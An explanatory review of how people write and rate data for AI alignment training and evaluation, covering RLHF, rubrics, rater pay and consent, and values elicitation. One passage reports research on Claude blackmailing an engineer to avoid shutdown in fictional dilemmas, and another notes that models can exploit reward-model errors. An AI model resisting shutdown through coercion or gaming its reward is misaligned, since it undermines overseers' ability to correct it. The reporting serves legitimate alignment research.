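# Human-written data for training and evaluating AI alignment: sources, consent and representativeness

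## What do people write for AI alignment, and where is it used?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. That alone does not make them helpful, truthful or safe. Much of alignment work is therefore further training, in which developers use smaller, more carefully chosen material and test the result before and after release. People write part of this material: answers for the model to imitate, choices between answers, scoring criteria, and descriptions of their own experience.

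Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish data workers, model developers, end users, and people who are affected by a system but never use it. Their category of data workers includes annotators who label or rank text, moderators who look for harmful output, and everyone whose web pages ended up in the training data, often without their knowledge. They add that annotators often apply values chosen by someone else, such as a project manager or the client who ordered the data. A *rater* is anyone who judges or labels AI answers, from a crowd worker doing short paid tasks online to an expert with professional training in the subject.

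### One question, four kinds of material

In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot, "I've been on an antidepressant for a year and I feel fine now. Can I just stop taking it?"

A *demonstration* is an answer that a person writes as an example of how the AI should respond. A doctor might write: "I'm glad you're feeling well. Please talk to whoever prescribed it before you change anything, because whether and how to stop depends on your history and on the medicine. What has made you think about stopping now?" A model can learn content, tone and order from this answer, including the habit of asking a question back, but it can't learn which of these features mattered, because training gives the opening pleasantry as much weight as the advice to see the prescriber. The text also doesn't show what would make an answer slightly worse and what would make it dangerous.

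A *preference judgement* is a person's choice between two or more AI answers, or a rating of one. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer like the doctor's (A) and a breezier one (B): "Plenty of people come off these once they feel better. You know your own body best." A rater picks A and notes: "B is friendlier, but it leaves the person alone with a decision that needs a doctor." Such judgements are useful when few people could write an excellent answer but many can recognise the better of two. Without the note, the choice doesn't show whether the rater preferred A for its medical caution, its length or its closing question, any of which could have decided it. It also doesn't show whether A is good or only better than B. A rating on a scale at least records how good the rater thinks each answer is. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) notes that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically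 striking answers, while ratings preserve finer differences between people's views.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points, for scoring an answer. Two items for the antidepressant question might read "Advises the user to speak to the prescriber before changing the dose: +8 points" and "States or implies that stopping at once is safe for everyone: −10 points". The reasons for a score are explicit, and a second person can check each item separately. But a rubric misses whatever its author left out, so with these two items, a curt, cold reply that tells the user to speak to the prescriber first would earn all eight points.

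A *first-person account* is a person's own description of an experience, a dilemma or what mattered to them. A patient might write: "I stopped on my own last spring. I felt well, and I was embarrassed that I still needed tablets. Everyone told me to ring the doctor. Nobody asked about the embarrassment." A model, or the person designing its training, can learn from this why somebody asks the question and how a correct answer can still fail to address what matters to them. The account gives no evidence about whether stopping is safe or how many patients feel the same. It also has no score attached, so somebody has to turn it into something usable, perhaps a third rubric item ("Asks why the user wants to stop"), a test conversation, or a document for the model to read in training.

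### How the material enters training

The standard sequence became widely known through InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps, and most later methods are variations on them.

**Supervised fine-tuning** uses the demonstrations. For each prompt (the user's request), the developer adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the answer a person wrote more probable. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The model then imitates the style of the demonstrations when it answers new requests.

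**Reward modelling** uses the preference judgements. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into 6 to 36 pairs. A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to predict which answer people would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward *r*. To connect these numbers with the choices people made, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

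P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the cautious answer about the antidepressant has a reward of 1.5 and the breezy one a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, that a rater will choose the cautious answer. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards affects the prediction, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The formula leaves out the rater's written reason and who the rater was. The second omission matters once people with different views share one reward model.

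In the next stage, **reinforcement learning**, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting point, because a model optimised too strongly for reward can exploit the reward model's errors. They used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage, which extends a limited number of human judgements to many answers that no rater has read.

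In direct preference optimization, developers train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Developers can also use rubrics to calculate the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. One language model, acting as an *AI judge*, checked a smaller model's answers against these criteria. The judging cost about $12 in total. The smaller model's average score on 81 prompts outside the training set rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is probably overstated, because the experimenters used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model.

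Evaluation uses the same kinds of material as training. Raters compare the new model's answers with an older model's or grade them on a scale, or a person or AI judge applies a rubric. The instructions matter as much as they do in training. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The two instructions could lead the same rater to opposite choices on a question like the antidepressant one.

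### InstructGPT's labelers

InstructGPT showed that a modest amount of human data can greatly improve a model's answers. Labelers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the learned weights) to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, which had 175 billion. It also showed that "human preferences" can mean the preferences of a small number of people.

The data came from about 40 contractors OpenAI hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the group was "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of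 the time.

The researchers checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of these particular contractors. New labelers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate. The researchers also split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgements they had trained on. The preferences therefore carried over to other people, but the new labelers came from the same vendors, so the test is weak evidence of what people in other places and circumstances would prefer.

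The researchers had an influence alongside the contractors, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. So did OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. For much of the project, those customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The paper reported all of this, but according to a 2025 analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

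### What people still supply in 2026

Four years later, models write much of the training text and do much of the rating, partly because they are cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one human preference example at about $1.30, estimated from an earlier project's payments to crowd workers, and the cost of a model-written example with an AI judge's label at one to two cents. When equal sums were spent on each, up to $1,000, the human data never produced the better model, according to the AI judge that scored the results.

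The writing still left to people often comes earlier in the process. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, it begins with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority over its other guidance and training. It has named lead authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. Anthropic also provides for supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice. A few paragraphs written by a handful of staff could therefore shape every answer Claude gives about stopping an antidepressant.

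How such a text becomes training data is clearest in work that Anthropic published in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their most efficient remedy was a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Almost none of its wording came from people:

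- The researchers supplied the constitution, a summary of the behaviour that worried them, and the prompts that ran the process.
- Claude listed the relevant principles, invented scenarios, and wrote the users' messages as well as the standing instructions for each conversation.
- Claude then reviewed and rewrote those messages, following notes from the researchers. One note complained that the "users" did not sound human: they opened with "Hi there", gave their names, and organised their thoughts far too well.
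- Claude drafted an answer, and a new instance of Claude rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

The last rewrite mattered most. Training on the finished set reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. Training on some 10,000 model-written examples in which the AI declined to misbehave, in dilemmas much like the test, had lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for the refusal worked much better. Selecting examples with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training worked worse than selecting them with an AI judge. The researchers suspect that the preference model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

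Models also wrote the other material in the study, which included more than 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and fiction about AIs that behave well. People contributed a set of principles, a diagnosis and considerable editorial direction. The results come from Anthropic's tests of its own small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that other laboratories may not get the same effect.

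Anthropic still uses crowd workers. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that workers on data platforms carry out "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who allowed their use in training or pressed a feedback button, along with data from employees' use of internal models. It also lists preference data and synthetic data, which is text that models generate. It does not give the share of any source, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Claude's post-training relies on human writing.

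Experts have kept a larger role in mental health, the field closest to the antidepressant question. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal answers, which are demonstrations in the original sense. Others analysed the model's answers, rated their safety, or commented on the general approach. OpenAI also used written guides to good and bad behaviour, measurements on real traffic, and automated tests of over 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. In a review of more than 1,800 answers, the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors, so clinical training did not eliminate disagreement about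 the right answer.

Experts also write tests, such as *HealthBench Professional*, a set of medical test cases from OpenAI. It consists of conversations written by physicians, with rubrics that three or more physicians drafted and then agreed on. Such rubrics are expensive, and a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), treats rubrics written by experts, by models, and by the two together as established alternatives. It is still unclear how good the model-written ones are. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics which models wrote without any examples shared little wording with human ones and matched them only moderately in meaning. A rubric with different wording is not necessarily worse, and *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting scores instead. In its method, a model drafts several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good answers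 from bad, and repairs it. With scores from expert rubrics as the standard, this method's scores aligned 9% better than those of the best rival method.

AI judges also need human judgements to check them against. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested one on 29,511 decisions about whether a medical answer met a criterion. Two to five physicians had also made each decision. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.698 against the physicians, slightly higher than the 0.672 they scored against one another. Other checks are much smaller. Banerjee and colleagues validated their judge on 50 comparisons per task, with two of the paper's authors as the human raters. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two raters 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time.

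Agreement with people is also an incomplete test of an AI judge, because two judges can match human choices equally often and still err in different directions. The judge in *MeditronFO* was more lenient than OpenAI's original grader on criteria specific to a single case and stricter on general ones, so their scores are not directly comparable. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias related to answer length in three of the four AI judges it compared.

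## How are writers and raters recruited, instructed and paid?

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through a freelance marketplace and a data company. AI developers still use such suppliers, but now also buy from marketplaces that specialise in doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Volunteers, visitors to voting websites and ordinary users also supply data without pay. The recruitment channel affects who can take part and how much the developer can find out about them.

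| Channel | Who can join | Barriers | Pay | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd platforms, such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific | People who register in a country the platform serves | The buyer's filters, such as age or country | A price per task, which the buyer sets | Answers to the buyer's own questions and filters |
| Outsourcing firms, such as GlobalLogic and Sama | People whom the firm or its subcontractors hire | Hiring requirements, language, location | Usually an hourly wage | Whatever the firm passes on |
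| Expert marketplaces, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake | People with a degree, licence or career in the field | Interviews, tests, background checks | A contract rate, hourly or per task | Credentials and test results, through the marketplace |
| Volunteer projects, such as OpenAssistant and Aya | Anyone with internet access and spare time | Review by other volunteers | None | What volunteers choose to disclose |
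| Open voting sites, such as LMArena | Any visitor | Checks for bots and manipulation | None, apart from free use of the models | The prompt and the vote, but no verified background |
| Feedback buttons | Users of the product | Never using the product or never pressing the button | None | The rated answer, and whatever the account reveals |

On a crowd platform, a client posts tasks in bulk, workers pick the ones they want, and the platform pays them the client's price minus its fee, according to ICCR's *Exploitation of Data Workers*. In a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, participants were split about evenly between the United States, India and the rest of the world, and about 60% also had another job. Clients can change both the pay and the mix of people. For an experiment on hate speech, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (*Two Contrasting Data Annotation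 Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, 2021) recruited 60 adults in the UK through Mechanical Turk, half men and half women, and paid them at least £16 an hour. They recorded nothing else about the workers' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether age or ethnicity affected the answers. Prolific, which many academic researchers use, keeps participants' answers to screening questions, which clients can use to select people.

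Outsourcing firms hire workers and assign them to clients' projects. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) describes millions of data workers, disproportionately in the Global South, where jobs are scarce and regulation is weak. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, TIME reported in 2023 that the firm Sama had paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to label toxic text for OpenAI. Rates are higher in the United States. The Guardian's Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, for an investigation that the sociologist Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Wages there started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", some of whom had specialist knowledge. Most of the early recruits were teachers.

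Expert marketplaces advertise far higher rates. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists $20 to $185 an hour for contract roles at Mercor and up to $1,000 at Surge AI for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates do not show how many hours of work anyone gets. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but earlier in 2026 it put the number working in a given week at around 30,000. If both figures are roughly right, fewer than one in a hundred members work in a given week.

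The pool is also not a cross-section of each profession. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates who cannot find work. A buyer who asks for "experienced editors" may therefore get mostly editors who have lost work, and will not be able to tell this from their credentials.

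Volunteer projects were an early alternative to paid data. In OpenAssistant, which the non-profit LAION organised in 2022 and 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations and rated one another's contributions. Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere's research arm, had about 3,000 contributors from 119 countries write and correct examples in languages that commercial datasets had neglected. Both projects avoided paying per item but depended on people with free time and an interest in AI or in their language.

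LMArena collects preference judgements from visitors. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Visitors write their own prompts, so the prompts are more varied than a vendor's list, but a vote on a legal question could come from someone with or without legal training. Feedback buttons in products reach even more people. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* points out that users who check or improve AI outputs are usually unpaid. Since most people have no reason to rate an answer that is merely adequate, the ratings probably over-represent answers that delighted or irritated users.

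### One expert job, from interview to review

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge in 2026. One, identified by the pseudonym Katya, had been a freelance journalist before moving into content marketing, where AI had automated much of the work. She found Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriters that offered $45 an hour and up. Her background in journalism suits AI training, which Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes as essentially editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

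An AI voice named Melvin interviewed Katya and asked detailed questions about her résumé. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, says that Mercor's standard interview lasts 20 minutes and that the software assesses reasoning, communication and knowledge of the field. Candidates can repeat the interview up to three times, and for some roles they must first write an analysis of AI answers using a rubric. Mercor offered Katya a job a few weeks after her interview. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

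Katya's project already had hundreds of workers. Each wrote a prompt that somebody might give a chatbot, then the ideal answer (a demonstration), and then a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal (a rubric). A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the material. Managers called the AI developer only "the client", and Katya never learned what the data was for.

Documents from a similar project at Handshake, a careers platform that moved into AI training, show what such a task looks like. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes Project Stagecraft, which pays at least $50 an hour and has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. Their occupations came from a list of more than 400, including commercial pilot, pharmacist and soil scientist. Each contractor invents a persona in their own occupation and gives it a goal,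 reference documents and something to produce. In one example, a theatre's financial manager needs a payroll spreadsheet for local musicians that follows an extract from their union agreement. The ideal answer would be the finished spreadsheet. Two invented examples of items its rubric might include are "Applies the agreement's overtime rate to every hour above the limit: +6 points" and "Leaves out a payment that the agreement requires: −8 points".

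Handshake told contractors to write the request as they would to a colleague, without adding detail they assume an AI needs. This matters because a prompt that spells out every step would test only whether the model can follow steps. Handshake then reviews the work twice, once with an industry expert, and OpenAI reviews it again. These checks catch factual errors, but they also let three parties replace the contractor's idea of good work with their own. When OpenAI's clinicians reviewed mental health answers, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases, so what counts as ideal could well depend on who reviews it.

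Developers want rubrics because most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can test code by running it, but it cannot test a legal memo that way. A rubric lets an AI judge score any number of new answers, whereas a demonstration gives the model one good answer. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive explains why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text and why his company pays poets $150 an hour.

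Some clients accept only prompts that their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". Clients thus avoid paying for data on things the model can already do, but the resulting collection reflects one model's weaknesses and is a poor guide to what people ordinarily ask. Adding to it also gets harder. A linguist who used to submit three or four rubrics a week told Dzieza that by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, and the project soon ended.

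Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it within the week. People in the industry say projects stop and start because of how developers work. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from chemists. Work then stops while the developer tests how the data affected the model, and the next order may be for something else or may never come.

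### Apply the rule, or give your own view

The buyer has to choose between two kinds of instruction, which Röttger and colleagues call *prescriptive* and *descriptive*. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply the buyer's rule, whatever they think of it. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own view. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive instructions, while a researcher who studies what different people find hateful wants descriptive ones.

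A rater who is asked for a personal opinion may well call an invented post such as "Everyone who still drives a diesel is scum" hateful. Under a rule that hate speech must be both abusive and aimed at a protected group, the same rater should label it "not hate speech", because diesel drivers are not a protected group. Both labels are correct for the question the rater was asked.

Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 workers. They chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one. The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The rule group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines to consult. The control group answered the second question with only a brief definition.

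| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Brief definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often the raters use each label:

κ = (P − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. For the opinion group, P is 0.739 and the published figures imply a Pe of about 0.674. Kappa is therefore 0.065/0.326, or 0.20. Chance alone would produce most of the 74% agreement, because raters gave the more common of the two labels about four times out of five.

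Raters in the control group, who received a brief definition, agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Raters given a rule with little detail apparently fill the gaps with their own views. A developer that tells raters to choose "the more helpful and harmless answer" may believe it has issued a rule when it has collected opinions without knowing whose. Röttger and colleagues regard such data as an undesirable middle ground, since it neither records a range of views properly nor applies one view consistently. Their example is a hate speech dataset whose criteria included the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which left each rater to decide what was problematic.

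Detailed rules also have drawbacks. Somebody must choose the one view that the data will express, and everyone else has no say. Outsiders can inspect and dispute a written rule, but commercial confidentiality removes much of that advantage. Bansal learned of a change in the rules for Google's raters only because workers talked and the Guardian saw a copy. According to that document, from April 2025 a model's repetition of a slur or other harmful content no longer counted as a safety violation if the user had introduced it. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed, although in December 2024 it had added an exception for cases where public benefit outweighs harm. Even so, the same rater could have marked an answer that repeated a user's slur as a violation in 2024 and as acceptable a year later. If the two years of ratings were pooled, the change in guidelines would look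 like disagreement between raters.

One remedy is to record the rule behind each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that raters normally do not note which guideline they relied on, so the link between rule and example is lost during labelling. Its method stores the applicable guidelines with every item. When a rule changes, the developer could then find and relabel only the affected items.

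### When agreement is a sign of quality

Buyers often check raters by comparing them with one another. This makes sense when the instructions are prescriptive. If four people apply a rule one way and the fifth applies it another way, either the fifth has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the buyer can correct the label or rewrite the rule. High agreement shows only that people can follow the rule, and does not prove that the rule is good.

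With descriptive instructions, the same check can remove the differences in preference that the buyer paid to record. Suppose five raters see two replies to the person who wants to stop taking an antidepressant. One reply is warm and asks what prompted the question; the other says in two sentences to speak to the prescriber first. If the instruction is "Choose the answer that gives the advice most directly, and ignore tone", all five should pick the second. If it is "Choose the answer you would rather have received", three may pick the warm reply and two the direct one. Four of the ten possible pairs of raters then agree, which is 40%. If the platform removes raters who often depart from the majority, and both of those who preferred the direct reply go, agreement rises to 100%, although nobody has judged more carefully. A model trained on the remaining votes will be trained as if everybody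 wanted warmth.

Disagreement in descriptive data can also come from carelessness, which Röttger and colleagues acknowledge is hard to tell apart from real differences of opinion. Agreement scores can't distinguish an unusual opinion from a misread question. It is safer to check each rater individually, for instance by showing an item twice to see whether the answer changes, or by asking a question with an indisputable answer. The buyer should also keep rater-level data (each person's separate answers), since these can't be recovered from a majority label.

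Raters may also agree because of pressure. At GlobalLogic, several raters scored the same case, and those who differed had to attend a "consensus meeting". Such meetings are in principle a sensible way to find unclear guidelines, but one worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the score. Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway such groups. The final record contains two matching scores and no trace of the dispute, so it looks better than an accurate record of the disagreement would.

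### Pay, time and what reaches the data

AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks after a trial with union members, and this approach probably attracted people with complaints. The results are therefore better evidence that these problems exist at many firms (the respondents worked for 28) than of how common they are.

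Workers earn less per hour than the advertised rate partly because some of their time is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with workers for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors. One British worker did 36 hours of paid work at a starting rate of $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training. Even if every paid hour earned the full rate, he averaged $11.25 an hour over the 48 hours. Workers in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated that they earned $4 to $7 an hour, counting all their unpaid time. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's enquiry but did not answer its specific questions. Outlier's general manager said that tens of thousands of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars on the platform in a year.

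None of these investigations compared the quality of data from well-paid and badly paid workers, so the effect of pay on AI models has to be inferred, though some of the inferences are strong. Workers who are not paid for studying the guidelines have a reason to skim them, and the experiment on hate speech suggests that people who don't understand a rule well fall back on their own opinions. In the American survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had not been adequately trained.

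Time limits affect what a rater can check. One GlobalLogic worker's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Under such a limit, a fluent answer with a buried error is more likely to score well, because raters notice fluency at once but need time to find the error. More than half of the American respondents who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work.

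Time pressure can also distort the buyer's figures for how long tasks take. At Mercor, monitoring software counted working time to the second, and slow workers risked removal from the project. A television producer told Dzieza that he turned the software off while he read the instructions and worked unpaid when he went over the target, so his recorded times would have made the target look realistic. A retail specialist turned to chatbots for help after the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, although data companies forbid their use.

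In December 2024, Google told its contract raters not to skip prompts outside their expertise, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One writer at GlobalLogic had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert on the subject. If the note is lost when scores are averaged, the developer receives a medical rating from someone who did not feel able to give one. Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", which would make them evaluation data instead of training data. That would limit the harm from bad ratings but not eliminate it, because a company that measures its models badly may release the wrong one.

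Projects often end suddenly, even in the better-paid part of the industry. Mercor told thousands of people labelling videos for Meta at $21 an hour that their work was over, then invited them to do the same job for $16. The new project had no team leaders or help channels, so workers had nobody to ask when an instruction was unclear. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Even if that is true, experienced workers are lost when projects end this way. The median respondent in the American survey had been with their current employer for only a year.

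The risk of losing pay gives workers another reason to be cautious. Business Insider reported that some contractors on Handshake's projects for OpenAI lost up to several thousand dollars each after the company accused them of breaking its rules, and at least one was told they could not appeal. Handshake declined to comment on the pay disputes, and OpenAI did not respond. A contractor who can lose a week's earnings this way will probably write the answer a reviewer expects, even when their professional experience suggests a better one.

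Platforms also collect a great deal of information about their workers, though little of it helps anyone interpret the data. Facial scans, for example, may confirm that the person working is the one who passed the interview, but they don't show whether that person had time to read the guidelines. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, alleging extensive tracking and invasive biometric checks of Outlier's workers (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

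Working conditions also influence who stays. Respondents to the American survey valued remote work and flexible hours, and 34% reported a disability. Some respondents couldn't work in an ordinary workplace because of illness or caring duties. Tasks that appear without warning and vanish within minutes favour a different group, people who can sit at a computer all evening. A doctor between appointments or a parent putting children to bed will miss these tasks, even if both meet the buyer's criteria.

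## How are personal accounts and public views collected?

Collecting personal accounts and public views is more open-ended than hiring people through vendors and marketplaces, where the buyer defines the task, because the collectors hope to learn something they couldn't have put into the instructions. It also leaves more work for afterwards, because someone has to turn each account into training or test material, and meaning can be lost or added in the process.

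### Guided short stories

An hour-long interview gives a researcher plenty of detail but costs too much to repeat with hundreds of people. A survey with an empty text box is cheap but often gets thin answers. Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-narratives*, tried a middle way. They recruited 18- to 20-year-olds in the UK through Prolific and asked about difficult experiences on social media, in three stages:

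1. A chatbot asks a fixed set of questions in conversational form, covering what happened online and how the person interpreted it and reacted.
2. A language model extracts the answers and joins them into a short story, keeping the person's own words as far as possible. It writes three versions, which should differ only in the tone of the linking text.
3. The person picks the version that sounds most like them and can ask for changes.

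In the first two trials, with 100 and 30 participants, the researchers asked only for hypothetical stories because they did not yet know how the model would respond to real distress. For the third trial, which asked for real experiences, they recruited 269 people and dropped 15 who failed an attention check. The other 254 used both the chatbot and an ordinary text box with a similar question, in random order. Going by the published odds, about 86% then said the chatbot was better at helping them make sense of the experience, and about 64% said it captured their voice better. The advantage in capturing their voice was the smallest of the chatbot's five in the direct comparison, and arguably the most important for anyone who wants first-hand evidence. Participants also had more privacy concerns about the chatbot.

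All of these are participants' impressions. Skeggs and colleagues did not report what the stories contained, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot's versions were fuller or more accurate than what people typed into the box. They did compare the stories with the raw answers in the first trial, and found no invented events but some invented feelings. One person had written that an experience "made me feel sad and lazy", and the model added "like I wasn't living up to my potential". More than ten participants liked this kind of expansion, while two complained about it. In the second trial, one participant realised that this was what they had been thinking only when they read the finished story. The tool may have helped them reach a real insight, or it may have offered a plausible phrase that they adopted.

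*Youth Perspectives on Social Media Harms* has since used the method on a larger scale, gathering 901 accounts of recent harms. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) brings the method closer to AI training by collecting such stories from people who label data. Participants first state their connection to the topic and how long they have had it. A chatbot then talks to them, guided by seven aspects of life that it must never name, including dialect, disability and work. The model that writes up the conversation must keep the participant's words, add nothing, and cover at least three aspects of their experience. These instructions conflict if the participant has mentioned only one. The resulting stories averaged 174 words.

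### From a choice to a statement of values

A story shows what happened to someone, but a developer may want to know which considerations should guide an answer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to find out. They recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests that a chatbot might receive:

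- "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion", followed by a plea for advice.
- A parent's complaint about a ten-year-old who sits at the computer instead of doing homework, ending "How can I make him behave properly?"
- "Can you describe what weapons the Jan 6th rioters used?"

A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked people what an AI should consider when it responds. Some people began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", which gives little guidance on how the AI should respond. The chatbot then asked what they pay attention to when they act on that belief, or what good the rule protects. If that didn't help, it asked about a time when they lived by the value, or about somebody they admire for it. It then tried to discard purely practical considerations. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for instance, whether the place is open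 is practical, but whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects something they value.

The result is a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit. In the study, 97% of participants produced a card. On abortion, a single reply could both encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, a criterion the researchers associate with the left, and help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, a criterion they associate with the right.

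To decide which values should take priority, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the result a *moral graph*. It contained 85 values, after they merged duplicates, and 100 arrows.

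They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally devised for web pages. A value earns credit from each arrow that points to it, and more credit if the arrow comes from a value that itself ranks highly:

score of a value = c + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the values pointing to it, each divided by its number of outgoing arrows)

Here c is a small constant and 0.85 is the usual setting. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. B scores c, A scores c + 0.85c = 1.85c, and D scores c + 0.85 × 1.85c, or about 2.57c. Simply counting arrows would tie A and D. The idea is that a good judgement can build on earlier ones, so a value held by few people can still rank highest.

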